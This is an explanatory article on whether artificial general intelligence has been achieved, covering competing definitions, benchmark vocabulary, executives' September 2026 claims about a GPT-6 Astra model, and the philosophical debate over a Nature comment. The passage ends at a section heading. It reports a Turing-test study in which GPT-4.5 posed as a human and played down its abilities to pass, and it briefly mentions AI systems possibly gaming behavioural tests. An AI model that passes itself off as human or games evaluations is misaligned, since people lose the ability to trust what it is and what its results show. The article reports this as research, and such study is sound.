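# Has AGI been achieved? The dispute over whether the milestone still means anything

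## What AGI has meant and who has declared it achieved

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with the broad ability of a human mind, unlike a program that does one job, such as playing chess or recognising faces. Several AI companies, including OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, say they aim to build it. No definition is generally accepted, and people disagree about how broad and how good the ability must be and how to measure it. Still, some researchers and executives have announced since 2023 that AGI exists. The best-known announcements came in September 2026, within days of OpenAI's release of its GPT-6 Astra model, and revived an older argument about whether the term refers to anything real.

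### Where the term came from

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the term "AGI" became popular in the late 1990s and early 2000s among people who wanted AI to return to its original aim of building a broadly capable machine. Some AI researchers thought their field was producing more and more systems like Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess. Such systems became known as "narrow" AI.

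AI was in one of its periodic slumps at the time, and Ben Goertzel, one of the pioneers of AGI research, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that anyone who talked of building thinking machines was considered "a nutcase". The label "AGI" also annoyed people, including Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research in those years and now teaches ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Germany. She heard it as a pejorative that divided the field into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time on games. She points out that some of the games research later helped the whole field.

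The meaning has since changed in two ways, the first of which concerns physical ability. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and also grease a car. A later test, often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, required a machine to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. Robots turned out to be bad at such tasks. Moravec's paradox, which dates from 1988, is the observation that what people find easy is often hard for machines, and the reverse. As the difficulty became clear, Mitchell told Scientific American, the usual definitions narrowed to cognitive tasks, and then to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

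Meanwhile, people have come to expect more ability from AGI. Goertzel and his colleagues assumed that machines would pass through human level on the way to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in most or all areas, and he still calls the human level "an arbitrary point". Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say AGI really mean superintelligence or are asking whether the machine is conscious. He treats generality and level of ability separately. The first large language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text by predicting the next word) were general even though they were barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task.

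### Five definitions side by side

Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin gave an early formal account in their 2007 collection *Artificial General Intelligence*. They described systems with some self-understanding and control over themselves that could solve various complex problems in various settings and learn to solve problems that were new to them. Their account does not use humans as a benchmark.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Franzen (2026) quoted this definition alongside the news of Astra's release in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. OpenAI has also defined AGI more loosely as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.

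François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzle tests, objected in 2019 to judging intelligence by skill at particular tasks, because a developer can make a system skilled at a task by giving it enough training data. He proposed measuring skill-acquisition efficiency instead, meaning how little experience a system needs to learn something new. On this view, AGI is a system that picks up unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as a person does.

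In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris replaced the single threshold for AGI with a scale of five levels above "No AI". An "emerging" AGI equals or slightly beats an unskilled person across a wide range of nonphysical tasks. A "competent" one reaches at least the median of skilled adults, "expert" and "virtuoso" correspond to the 90th and 99th percentiles, and "superhuman" means better than everyone. Morris and her colleagues rated ChatGPT "emerging" and thought "competent" came closest to what most people had meant by AGI. Scientific American pointed out that they did not specify which tasks to use or how many a system must handle to count as general.

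Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has held to a stricter standard than the lower levels of his own researchers' scale. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities people have, so a serious gap in any of them, such as creativity or long-term planning, disqualifies it.

| Definition | Match people or exceed them? | Most tasks or all? | Performance or learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
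| Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) | No human yardstick | A variety of complex problems | Both; learning is required |
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Exceed | Most economically valuable work | Performance |
| Chollet (2019) | Match human efficiency | Unfamiliar tasks in general | Learning |
| Google DeepMind's levels (2023) | Graded, from an unskilled person to better than everyone | A wide range of nonphysical tasks | Performance, with learning as one of the tasks |
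| Hassabis | Match | All cognitive abilities | Both; learning is one of the abilities |

The same machine can count as AGI under one of these definitions and not under another. A system that outdid professionals at most paid work would meet OpenAI's charter definition, but it would fail Chollet's and Hassabis's if it had to train on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes and retained nothing from one job to the next. A machine that started out knowing nothing and learned each trade as fast as a good apprentice would do well by Chollet's measure, but it would not meet OpenAI's until it had learned those trades.

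Small changes in wording can also affect how hard a definition is to meet. On the day of Astra's release, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, gave OpenAI's old definition as a system that can do all economically valuable work as well as people or better. The charter's definition requires a system to "outperform" people at "most" such work. Forlini's version is harder to meet because it covers all the work, but easier because the system only has to match people.

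### The vocabulary of test results

Much of the argument over whether a system is AGI relies on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI systems with each other or with people. For example, FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, is a collection of very hard mathematics problems sorted into tiers.

A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. OpenAI reported a score of 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and used the word "saturates" to describe the result. A better model could gain at most two more points there, so the test can measure little further progress.

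A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns at a problem. Changing the harness can greatly change a model's score. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026).

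Jaggedness is the uneven profile of a system that beats experts at some tasks and fails at others people find easy. Chatbots of 2024 that could write working computer programs were known for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". Astra's results may contain a milder case. It scored 98% on research-level mathematics, while OpenAI reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of tasks in desktop software. The two percentages are not on a common scale, and a person would not score 100% on either. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, does not think jaggedness rules AGI out. In an undated interview transcribed by the site Versolexis, he expected AGI within a couple of years and said it was "still going to be jagged" but would be able to do almost any intellectual task at a computer.

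### Declarations before Astra

In March 2023 Microsoft researchers published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a long report on their experiments with an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. They thought the model could reasonably be seen as an early and still incomplete AGI. That October, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, dropped the hedge "sparks" in an essay in the magazine *Noema* titled "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here". They pointed out that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

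Tyler Cowen, an economist who writes the blog *Marginal Revolution*, changed his mind more abruptly. In a post on Claude 3 Opus, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, he had called the concept poorly defined and asked whether a general intelligence should be able to dribble a basketball (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). When OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in April 2025, Cowen wrote in earnest that he took it to be AGI. He had little patience for benchmarks, and suggested instead that readers ask the model plenty of questions and then ask themselves how much smarter they had expected AGI to be.

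In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in a comment in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence by any reasonable standard.

The next declaration came in March 2026, when Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved. Fridman's test, which Fortune (2026) called very unusual, was whether an AI could start a technology company and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. Six months later, TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reported that Huang had pointed to the popularity of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. That popularity is some evidence that agents are useful, but it does not show that an AI could start and run such a company.

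### What Brockman said and did not say

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, at first to a limited set of organisations. Greg Brockman briefed reporters beforehand, describing AGI as a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He expected that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, adding "I think it might be about this model", a remark Gizmodo took from Wired's report. On whether Astra qualified as AGI, he told reporters "I think we're there" and left readers to decide for themselves. The Washington Post reported the remarks, which also appear in The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

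A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman did not say yes, but answered that the term was no longer a contractual trigger, as it had been in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to The New Stack's account, which Siegler quotes. He then closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

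Brockman stated a personal belief and guessed how history would date the event. OpenAI as a company made no declaration. News reports simplified this to different degrees. The Next Web's headline said Brockman had announced that AGI had arrived, while Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported more precisely that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and that Astra could eventually be seen as its arrival.

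He also named no definition, test or threshold. AGI Society, which runs the field's annual research conference, began its own review with that omission. His evidence was mostly computer use, the model's ability to work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages on a screen as a person would. Forlini reported that Brockman linked this ability to the start of the AGI era. The same day he posted on X that ARC-AGI-3 "is now saturated". The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs that benchmark, saw meaningful progress in the result but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

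OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, which measures performance on economically valuable work, bears much more directly on the company's charter definition of AGI. TechRepublic noted in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* that the launch materials did not include it. The omission is not evidence that Astra would have done badly, but it left anyone checking Brockman's belief against the company's own definition without the most relevant number.

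Brockman was looser still in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. "In some ways", he said, "we're into the AGI era now". He said the model that crosses "most people's AGI threshold" might be the previous one, Astra or the next. He and his colleagues had once imagined a moment everybody would recognise, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

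The interviewer asked whether AGI requires a model that keeps learning after training, rather than one that writes notes to itself. Brockman considered the mechanism a detail. He cared whether the system behaves like something that can learn from its user and adapt to their needs. This is the closest he came to a criterion for AGI, and learning is not part of the charter definition.

### Huang's post and the first replies

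On Sunday 6 September, three days after the launch, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", without Brockman's qualifications. He credited Astra and the 100,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips used to train it. Fortune (2026) reported that he had deleted an earlier version of the post that said 300,000. He also promised 400,000 more chips. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) contrasted his post with calls the same day from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

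Some replies were admiring. The head of a cryptocurrency company called Huang the "most credible referee". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, asked whether Huang, who sells the chips, might have a financial incentive to declare AGI. He also complained that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". The second complaint is more damaging, because a seller can be right about his product, but nobody can check a claim without a definition.

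Even people who want a definition of AGI disagree about which one to use. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, had earlier drawn up ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester accused Marcus in turn of moving the goalposts. It pointed out that he had helped develop a separate published definition of AGI, and that several of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence.

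Two Australian academics gave different reasons for doubt in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities, and was confident that people would find trivial things that defeat it but that an eight-year-old can do. He is applying a standard like Hassabis's and predicting uneven abilities. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, thinks AGI has no stable definition. She said that what counts as economically valuable work depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that "generally smarter than humans" does not specify which humans, at what, or with what tools. Better results from Astra could in principle resolve Walsh's doubt but not Johnson's, since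 a high score shows only that a system does well on that benchmark.

The people who first promoted the term did not agree either. Goertzel told Musser that he had been using Astra and that it did only what he could do himself, but faster. He found that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, thought that a truly intelligent system would not need to train on the whole internet, an objection much like Chollet's. Agüera y Arcas thought AGI had come years earlier, with language, so he saw no new threshold.

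Information Age reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on the podcast *Sources*. Siegler, a technology writer, agreed that it had become a marketing term and thought Brockman was simply using it as one. On 10 September AGI Society published a comparison of Astra with proposed tests going back to Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. It found evidence on several of the dimensions researchers have proposed, but no direct evaluation of Astra on others and no generally accepted test that could settle the matter.

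People now take four broad positions on the question. Some say AGI is already here, because language models can take on an open-ended range of tasks and general ability never required perfection or superhuman skill. Others say the term now covers so many standards that applying or withholding it no longer distinguishes one system from another. A third group says AGI was never a threshold that mattered, because the effects of AI depend on diffusion, its gradual spread into firms, institutions and daily life. A fourth says current systems still lack the abilities that count, such as continuing to learn from experience.

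## The case that AGI is already here

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, makes the fullest case so far that AGI is already here. It defines AGI and argues from that definition that existing language models qualify. Neither Greg Brockman nor Jensen Huang said what he meant by the term in September 2026. Four academics at the University of California San Diego wrote the comment: the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen, and David Danks, who works across data science, philosophy and policy.

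### From a definition to a verdict

They start from what they call a common informal definition, that a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. In their account, this takes both breadth (ability in many areas, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work) and depth (doing well in those areas). They offer no exact cut-off, because they think any precise line would be arbitrary. Instead, they work from clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't, however well they calculate. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a philosophy blog's discussion of the comment, quotes them on both points. One contributor there, Kenny Easwaran, noticed that they assume people have general intelligence and set aside the view that nobody does.

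They then reject four demands that they think critics wrongly make of machines. According to Johnson, who wrote about the work for the university, they argue that general intelligence does not require perfection, since experts make mistakes even in their own fields. It does not require mastery of everything, because no individual can do every cognitive task. They also argue that a machine need not work like a brain, because the brain is only one possible design, and need not be superintelligent, since people are not. Chen concluded that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too."

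Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had made a similar point about the ENIAC of 1945 in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. The machine was very slow by later standards, but people recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because its users could program it for many kinds of job. Later computers were better but no more general in that sense.

In a public lecture summarized in the Osher Lifelong Learning Institute's *The Case for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chen said that many experts disagree partly because of conceptual confusion, partly because of emotion and partly for commercial reasons. A company that wants to replace staff cares about reliability and profit, and Chen and colleagues think such concerns have wrongly become part of the definition of intelligence.

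They group the evidence into a "cascade" of three levels. At the Turing-test level, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make. They judged that the best models of early 2026 had reached the first two levels.

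The last step is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for what we observe. We judge whether a colleague understands something without examining their brain. If they keep solving unfamiliar problems in several fields, intelligence becomes a more plausible explanation, and luck and memorised answers become less plausible. Chen and colleagues want the same reasoning applied to machines. They also point out that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we already have for the models, and hardly ever require an olympiad medal.

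Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, reject comparing AI with individual people because they see human intelligence as social, embodied and collective. That is a good reason not to say that a model has overtaken humanity. It is a weaker objection to the claim that AGI already exists, since we call individual people intelligent even though they learned most of what they know from others.

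### The Turing-test result

The best evidence for the Turing-test level is an experiment from the same university. In Alan Turing's imitation game, an interrogator chats by text with a person and a machine, and both try to pass as the human. Jones and Bergen (Benjamin, not Leon) ran this three-party version with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that supplies research participants, and reported the results in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each participant played eight rounds, four of them as interrogator. The interrogator messaged the person and the machine on a split screen for up to five minutes and then had to choose the human. The analysis covered 1,023 games with a median length of eight messages.

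| System | Instructions to adopt a persona? | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

A score of 50% would mean that interrogators could not tell the machine from the person. With the persona, GPT-4.5 scored higher than that among both the undergraduates (69%) and the Prolific workers (76%), so people picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person. The persona was a shy 19-year-old who liked internet culture, used slang, kept replies very short and did not know much about the world. Jones and Bergen chose it after trying five prompts and seven models, so the 73% is the score of the best combination they found. But they registered their hypotheses in advance, and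 the result for GPT-4.5 held in both groups.

Gullibility, a common criticism of the Turing test, cannot explain these figures, because random guessing would have picked GPT-4.5 about half the time and the interrogators were able to spot ELIZA. A bigger problem is that interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Those who took a witness for human because it *lacked* knowledge were among the most likely to be right. GPT-4.5 therefore had to seem less capable than it was, and the persona helped it do so. Jones and Bergen call the test a measure of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence. The result supports the modest claim that models can hold an adequate conversation, but the rest of the case for AGI has to come from harder tasks.

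### Mathematics and the superhuman level

In early 2026, the evidence that AI had produced original mathematics was weak. Models had solved some of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But according to a research paper quoted in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), the right expert could easily have settled any of the open questions the paper answered. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus added that some Erdős problems stay open because few people have looked at them. They cited the mathematician Terence Tao's view that the models mostly searched quickly through known techniques and recombined them.

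The results of autumn 2026 are much harder to explain away. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859, despite many attempts to prove it. Alpöge guided the approach part of the way. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) described an algorithm that disproves a standard assumption about the difficulty of a basic logic problem. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input.

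These results reach the superhuman level in mathematics and theoretical computer science, if that level means breakthroughs that few people achieve. Whether they are "revolutionary" is debatable, since a proof of a famous conjecture may not change how people think about the subject. The description also covers science in general, while these results come from fields where a computer can check the answer. But the argument that AGI is here doesn't depend on this level, because almost no human reaches it. The proofs matter more because they rule out the claim that the models can only repeat what they have read.

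### Parrots, world models, agency and hallucination

Chen and colleagues answer ten objections in their comment. The best known is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training text without understanding and so must fail on truly new problems. Chen and colleagues reply that models have solved new problems. Vannacci, who criticizes their conclusion, lists their evidence in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*: new mathematical problems, professional exams in different fields, working code, and skills carried over from one area to a distant one.

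A more technical version of the objection is that models interpolate, filling gaps between examples they have seen, but cannot extrapolate beyond them. One contributor to Leiter Reports said in February that there was no evidence of original proofs from language models and no reason to expect any, but models produced such proofs within the year. Another contributor doubted that the distinction is very useful, because a model's inputs vary in so many ways at once that almost any new one lies outside the training examples. A third thought that models do only interpolate, but that people mostly do the same, even in science. The parrot objection implied limits on what models could do, and at least in mathematics they have exceeded those limits.

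Critics say that language models lack a world model, the inner picture of their surroundings that real understanding needs. Chen and colleagues reply that a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. A system that can predict what happens to a glass when someone pushes it off a table has, to that extent, a model of glasses and tables. Ali Hasan objected on Daily Nous that this ignores the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The answers are right, but the person doesn't understand them. Chen and colleagues' definition does not address that case, because correct answers are enough to satisfy it.

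Brian Leiter, who runs Leiter Reports, raised a more practical difficulty from law. Judges often have political or social reasons for a decision that they leave out of the written opinion. Models trained on those opinions therefore decide cases as law students do, by applying only the official rules. Another contributor asked whether this showed a lack of intelligence or only ignorance. It looks more like ignorance, since a clever person who had read only court opinions would make the same mistake.

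Chen and colleagues have a harder time answering the objection about agency. They admit that language models do not form their own goals and that even AI agents usually act only when a user gives them a task. They compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which in their account answers accurately but only when asked, and conclude that intelligence does not require autonomy. Will Conner wrote on Daily Nous that he would have pressed a student for much more argument than that. A contributor to Leiter Reports made the opposing argument that a generally intelligent system must be able to work out what is worth doing, since nobody has specified the task in a new and open-ended situation, and that if the user always does this, the general intelligence belongs to the user.

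Another contributor answered that reasoning models already set themselves subgoals and return to them after a dead end, and that companies keep models from developing larger goals because they want predictable products. That may well be right about what models could do, but the objection concerns what they do now. Deciding what to work on is also a cognitive task that people perform every day, so it falls under Chen and colleagues' definition. The words "almost all" in that definition allow exceptions, but deciding what to work on is a large one.

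Chen and colleagues face a similar problem when they argue that intelligence doesn't require a body. They call the demand for a body anthropocentric, and point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech without being any less intelligent. Daniel Story replied on Daily Nous that their own definition is anthropocentric, since it refers to what humans can do. They could answer that moving a limb is not a cognitive task, but they would then need to explain which tasks are cognitive, and their comment doesn't do so.

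On hallucination, meaning a model's confident false statements, they reply that people also have false memories and biases and often assert them confidently. This shows that error alone does not rule out intelligence, but not that human and model errors are alike. A contributor to Daily Nous observed that a philosophy professor can usually tell you which answers might be unreliable, whereas a model's mistakes are unpredictable. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. They often gave the same ratings. When the evidence was thin or mixed, however, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give firm ratings even when the uncertainty was explicit in the material. Knowing when you might be wrong is part of good judgement, so this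 was a real gap in the models tested. Only new tests can show whether newer models still have it.

### Whether behaviour is enough

The remaining objections are to the last step of the argument, which infers intelligence from behaviour. The philosopher Tim Maudlin posted one of the oldest on both blogs. His example is a gigantic look-up table that lists a suitable reply to every possible typed input. It could handle any task done through a keyboard, but nobody would call the table intelligent, only the people who filled it in. Maudlin concludes that the definition fails immediately, because it is based only on what a system can do.

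This is correct as a point about definitions, since the table shows that the right behaviour does not logically guarantee intelligence. It does much less to weaken an inference to the best explanation, which doesn't claim a guarantee. Messages in Jones and Bergen's experiment could run to 300 characters. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27^300 possible strings of that length, or about 10^429, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Most of the strings are gibberish, but a real table would also have to cover whole sequences of messages. No such table exists, so we can rule it out as the explanation when a system answers well.

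Maudlin thinks this reply misses the point because his example was conceptual. He adds that an unintelligent system can produce mostly good answers without being larger than the universe, and cites language models as proof. But that assumes the models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute. A system of practical size cannot store an answer for everything, so it must produce most of its answers by some more general method. The table example doesn't settle whether that method counts as intelligence.

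*Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, a preprint by Quattrociocchi and colleagues, makes a related argument from psychology. In a 1964 study, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people from those without, and could then sort pictures they had never seen. Nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason abstractly. The same behaviour can come from very different processes, so the critics think it is a mistake to infer human abilities from human-like output.

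Chen and colleagues could accept what the critics say about the pigeons. The birds had one skill, and no one would infer general intelligence from that. The case for language models rests on many skills in unrelated areas, such as drafting contracts and debugging software. The news-source experiment also helps the critics less than they suppose. It found a difference in how people and models handled uncertainty, which is behaviour, so it supports observing more kinds of behaviour before drawing conclusions.

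The critics also accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the original meaning of AGI, while the other side accuses the critics of moving the goalposts. The critics cite a 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who described intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. That standard is stricter about goals and robustness, and the models of early 2026 may well have failed it. But it also defines intelligence by what a system achieves, so critics who rely on it cannot consistently object to defining intelligence through behaviour.

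One way forward is to look at how a system reached its answer. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) proposes criteria for this that apply to both people and machines. One is trial and revision, which requires a system to produce failed attempts and use them to shape the final result, rather than give a single answer and present it as the product of a search. A look-up table would fail this criterion, but a coding agent that runs its program, reads the error messages and makes changes in response would satisfy it. This approach partly meets Maudlin's demand that a machine get its results in a way "appropriately similar" to ours, without requiring it to have neurons.

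### Whether knowing the mechanism changes the inference

Maudlin has a second argument that does not depend on the table. A grocery shopper can usually tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If the shopper learns that many people have been making imitation apples, a glance is no longer enough. In the same way, he says, knowing that engineers built a machine to produce human-like answers should change what we conclude from those answers. This is a normal use of evidence, not prejudice against machines.

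Chen and colleagues treat a person and a language model as two black boxes and compare their outputs. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that only the person is a black box. We do not fully understand how minds produce behaviour, so when a person behaves intelligently, we have no explanation that competes with intelligence. We do have one for a language model, because engineers designed it to predict the next piece of text by statistical optimisation. To show that the model is also intelligent, someone would need evidence that this mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour.

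No machine could pass this test, because a computer's mechanism accounts for everything it does. Vannacci allows that AGI is possible in principle, but even a machine with every human ability would fail. People would presumably fail too if neuroscientists worked out the whole mechanism of the brain, yet we would still consider them intelligent and say we had found out how human intelligence works.

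"Predicting the next piece of text" also describes what engineers trained the model to do, but not how the trained model does it. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors to leave descendants, but that does not explain how anyone does algebra. Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. *Six misconceptions about large language models* says it is a mistake to treat next-word prediction as proof that a system has no access to meaning. It describes the claim that current models are AGI as the opposite mistake, because that claim treats broad competence as evidence of agency or human-like understanding.

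Maudlin's argument about the apples is stronger. A machine trained on a vast amount of human writing can sound thoughtful just by copying thoughtful people, so fluent prose is weaker evidence of intelligence from a model than from a stranger. A model's output is better evidence when the model had nothing to copy. The clearest example is a proof that no human had found, and a more ordinary one would be a good solution to a firm's unusual scheduling problem.

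### Imitation and the real thing

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects to functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in producing behaviour. For a functionalist, a machine that consistently behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent. Salvaggio argues that engineers have made this theory a design goal by building language models to produce the outward signs of thought, so it is circular to test the models by those same signs. In Salvaggio's view, we should say only that a model behaves as if it knows the law.

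The circularity is a real problem when the evidence is a persuasive conversation, but it mostly disappears when something outside the conversation determines whether the work is good. Salvaggio concedes this about programming, where code either runs or doesn't, and a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. The same applies to machine-checked proofs. Salvaggio's better examples are that a model writing about police violence has never felt a baton, and that one consoling a lonely person is not really there. These facts seriously limit what a model's words can mean to someone, but they concern experience and presence, which Chen and colleagues do not claim it has. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* similarly treats the worry that AI systems may game behavioural tests as most serious for claims about consciousness.

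In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) rejects the definition itself for three reasons. He argues that it is circular, because "cognitive" tasks are normally those that need intelligence. He also finds it too broad, like a definition of gold that mentions only its yellow, metallic look and so includes fool's gold. Finally, it lists things that intelligence makes possible, such as science and mathematics, without defining intelligence. Feser defines intelligence as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another.

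Chen and colleagues can answer the charge of circularity by pointing to their clear cases. People learned to recognise gold from samples, and could reason about new samples, long before anyone knew about atomic numbers. The complaint about fool's gold is harder to answer, because chemists eventually had a test that distinguished it from real gold. Feser thinks he has such a test for intelligence. He says computers respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning, so they can only simulate it. He compares them to stage magicians, whose tricks can become more convincing without ever becoming magic.

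The comparison with a magician is weaker than it looks, because an imitation sometimes produces the thing that matters. A magician who seems to saw an assistant in half has not done it, as a doctor could confirm, but a computer that seems to multiply two numbers does produce the product. Likewise, a valid proof is valid whatever produced it. If the capacity to reason logically that Feser describes can be judged by results, then the mathematics of 2026 is evidence that machines have it. If it consists in an inner grasp of meaning, no result could be evidence for or against it.

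A reader of Feser's blog asked him to name anything a computer will never be able to do because it lacks intelligence. Another reader defended Feser by saying that performance was beside the point, because a machine will not understand what it is doing, however impressive it looks. That position is consistent, and Chen and colleagues' argument does not refute it. But it is no longer about AGI as most of the field's definitions describe it, which is in terms of what a system can do or learn. Someone could agree with Feser about understanding and still expect machines to take over most scientific research.

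The appeal to clear cases has a weakness under any theory of meaning. It works best for things that resemble one of the cases, and language models do not closely resemble either people or calculators. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI's abilities to be uneven in a way that no familiar mind's are. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on the *Nature* comment, describes human-level intelligence as an assortment of related abilities and says that AI has it in one sense but not in another.

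## The case that the term AGI no longer distinguishes anything

Chen and colleagues' conclusion depends on their definition of AGI, and many of their critics use a different one. Some writers think the word has become the problem. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in an essay from the first half of 2026 that "AGI" had once been useful but that it was time to move on.

### Inside the fuzzy cloud

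Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of many related ideas rather than one specific point. She does not object to vagueness itself, since people can discuss vague ideas like love and justice as long as the listener knows roughly what the speaker means. According to jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg coined and popularised the term in 2002, when Goertzel needed a title for a book. "AGI" was a good enough name then for the far more capable systems that might come one day, because they were all so far away that it hardly mattered which of them a speaker meant.

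By 2026, in Toner's account, the best systems met some people's definitions of AGI and fell well short of others'. Serious people had announced its arrival in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was a decade or more away. Toner imagines three people who all say "AGI". One means OpenAI's o3 model with tools, another means an AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a human brain, consciousness included. They could spend an hour discussing how governments should prepare for AGI without noticing that they meant different things.

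Like Agüera y Arcas, she thinks the early chatbots were already general, so she dates the trouble back to November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The old contrast between AGI and narrow AI is about as vague as the term AGI, because people define narrow AI differently. For Toner, a narrow system does one specific thing, so ChatGPT was general by her definition. A commenter in *AGI is Here*, an online discussion, thinks the contrast makes the term clear enough to dismiss some definitions as wrong, but defines narrow AI as AI that can do some things as well as a human and not others. That would make a system narrow if it lacked even one human ability.

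### Why uneven progress pulls the definitions apart

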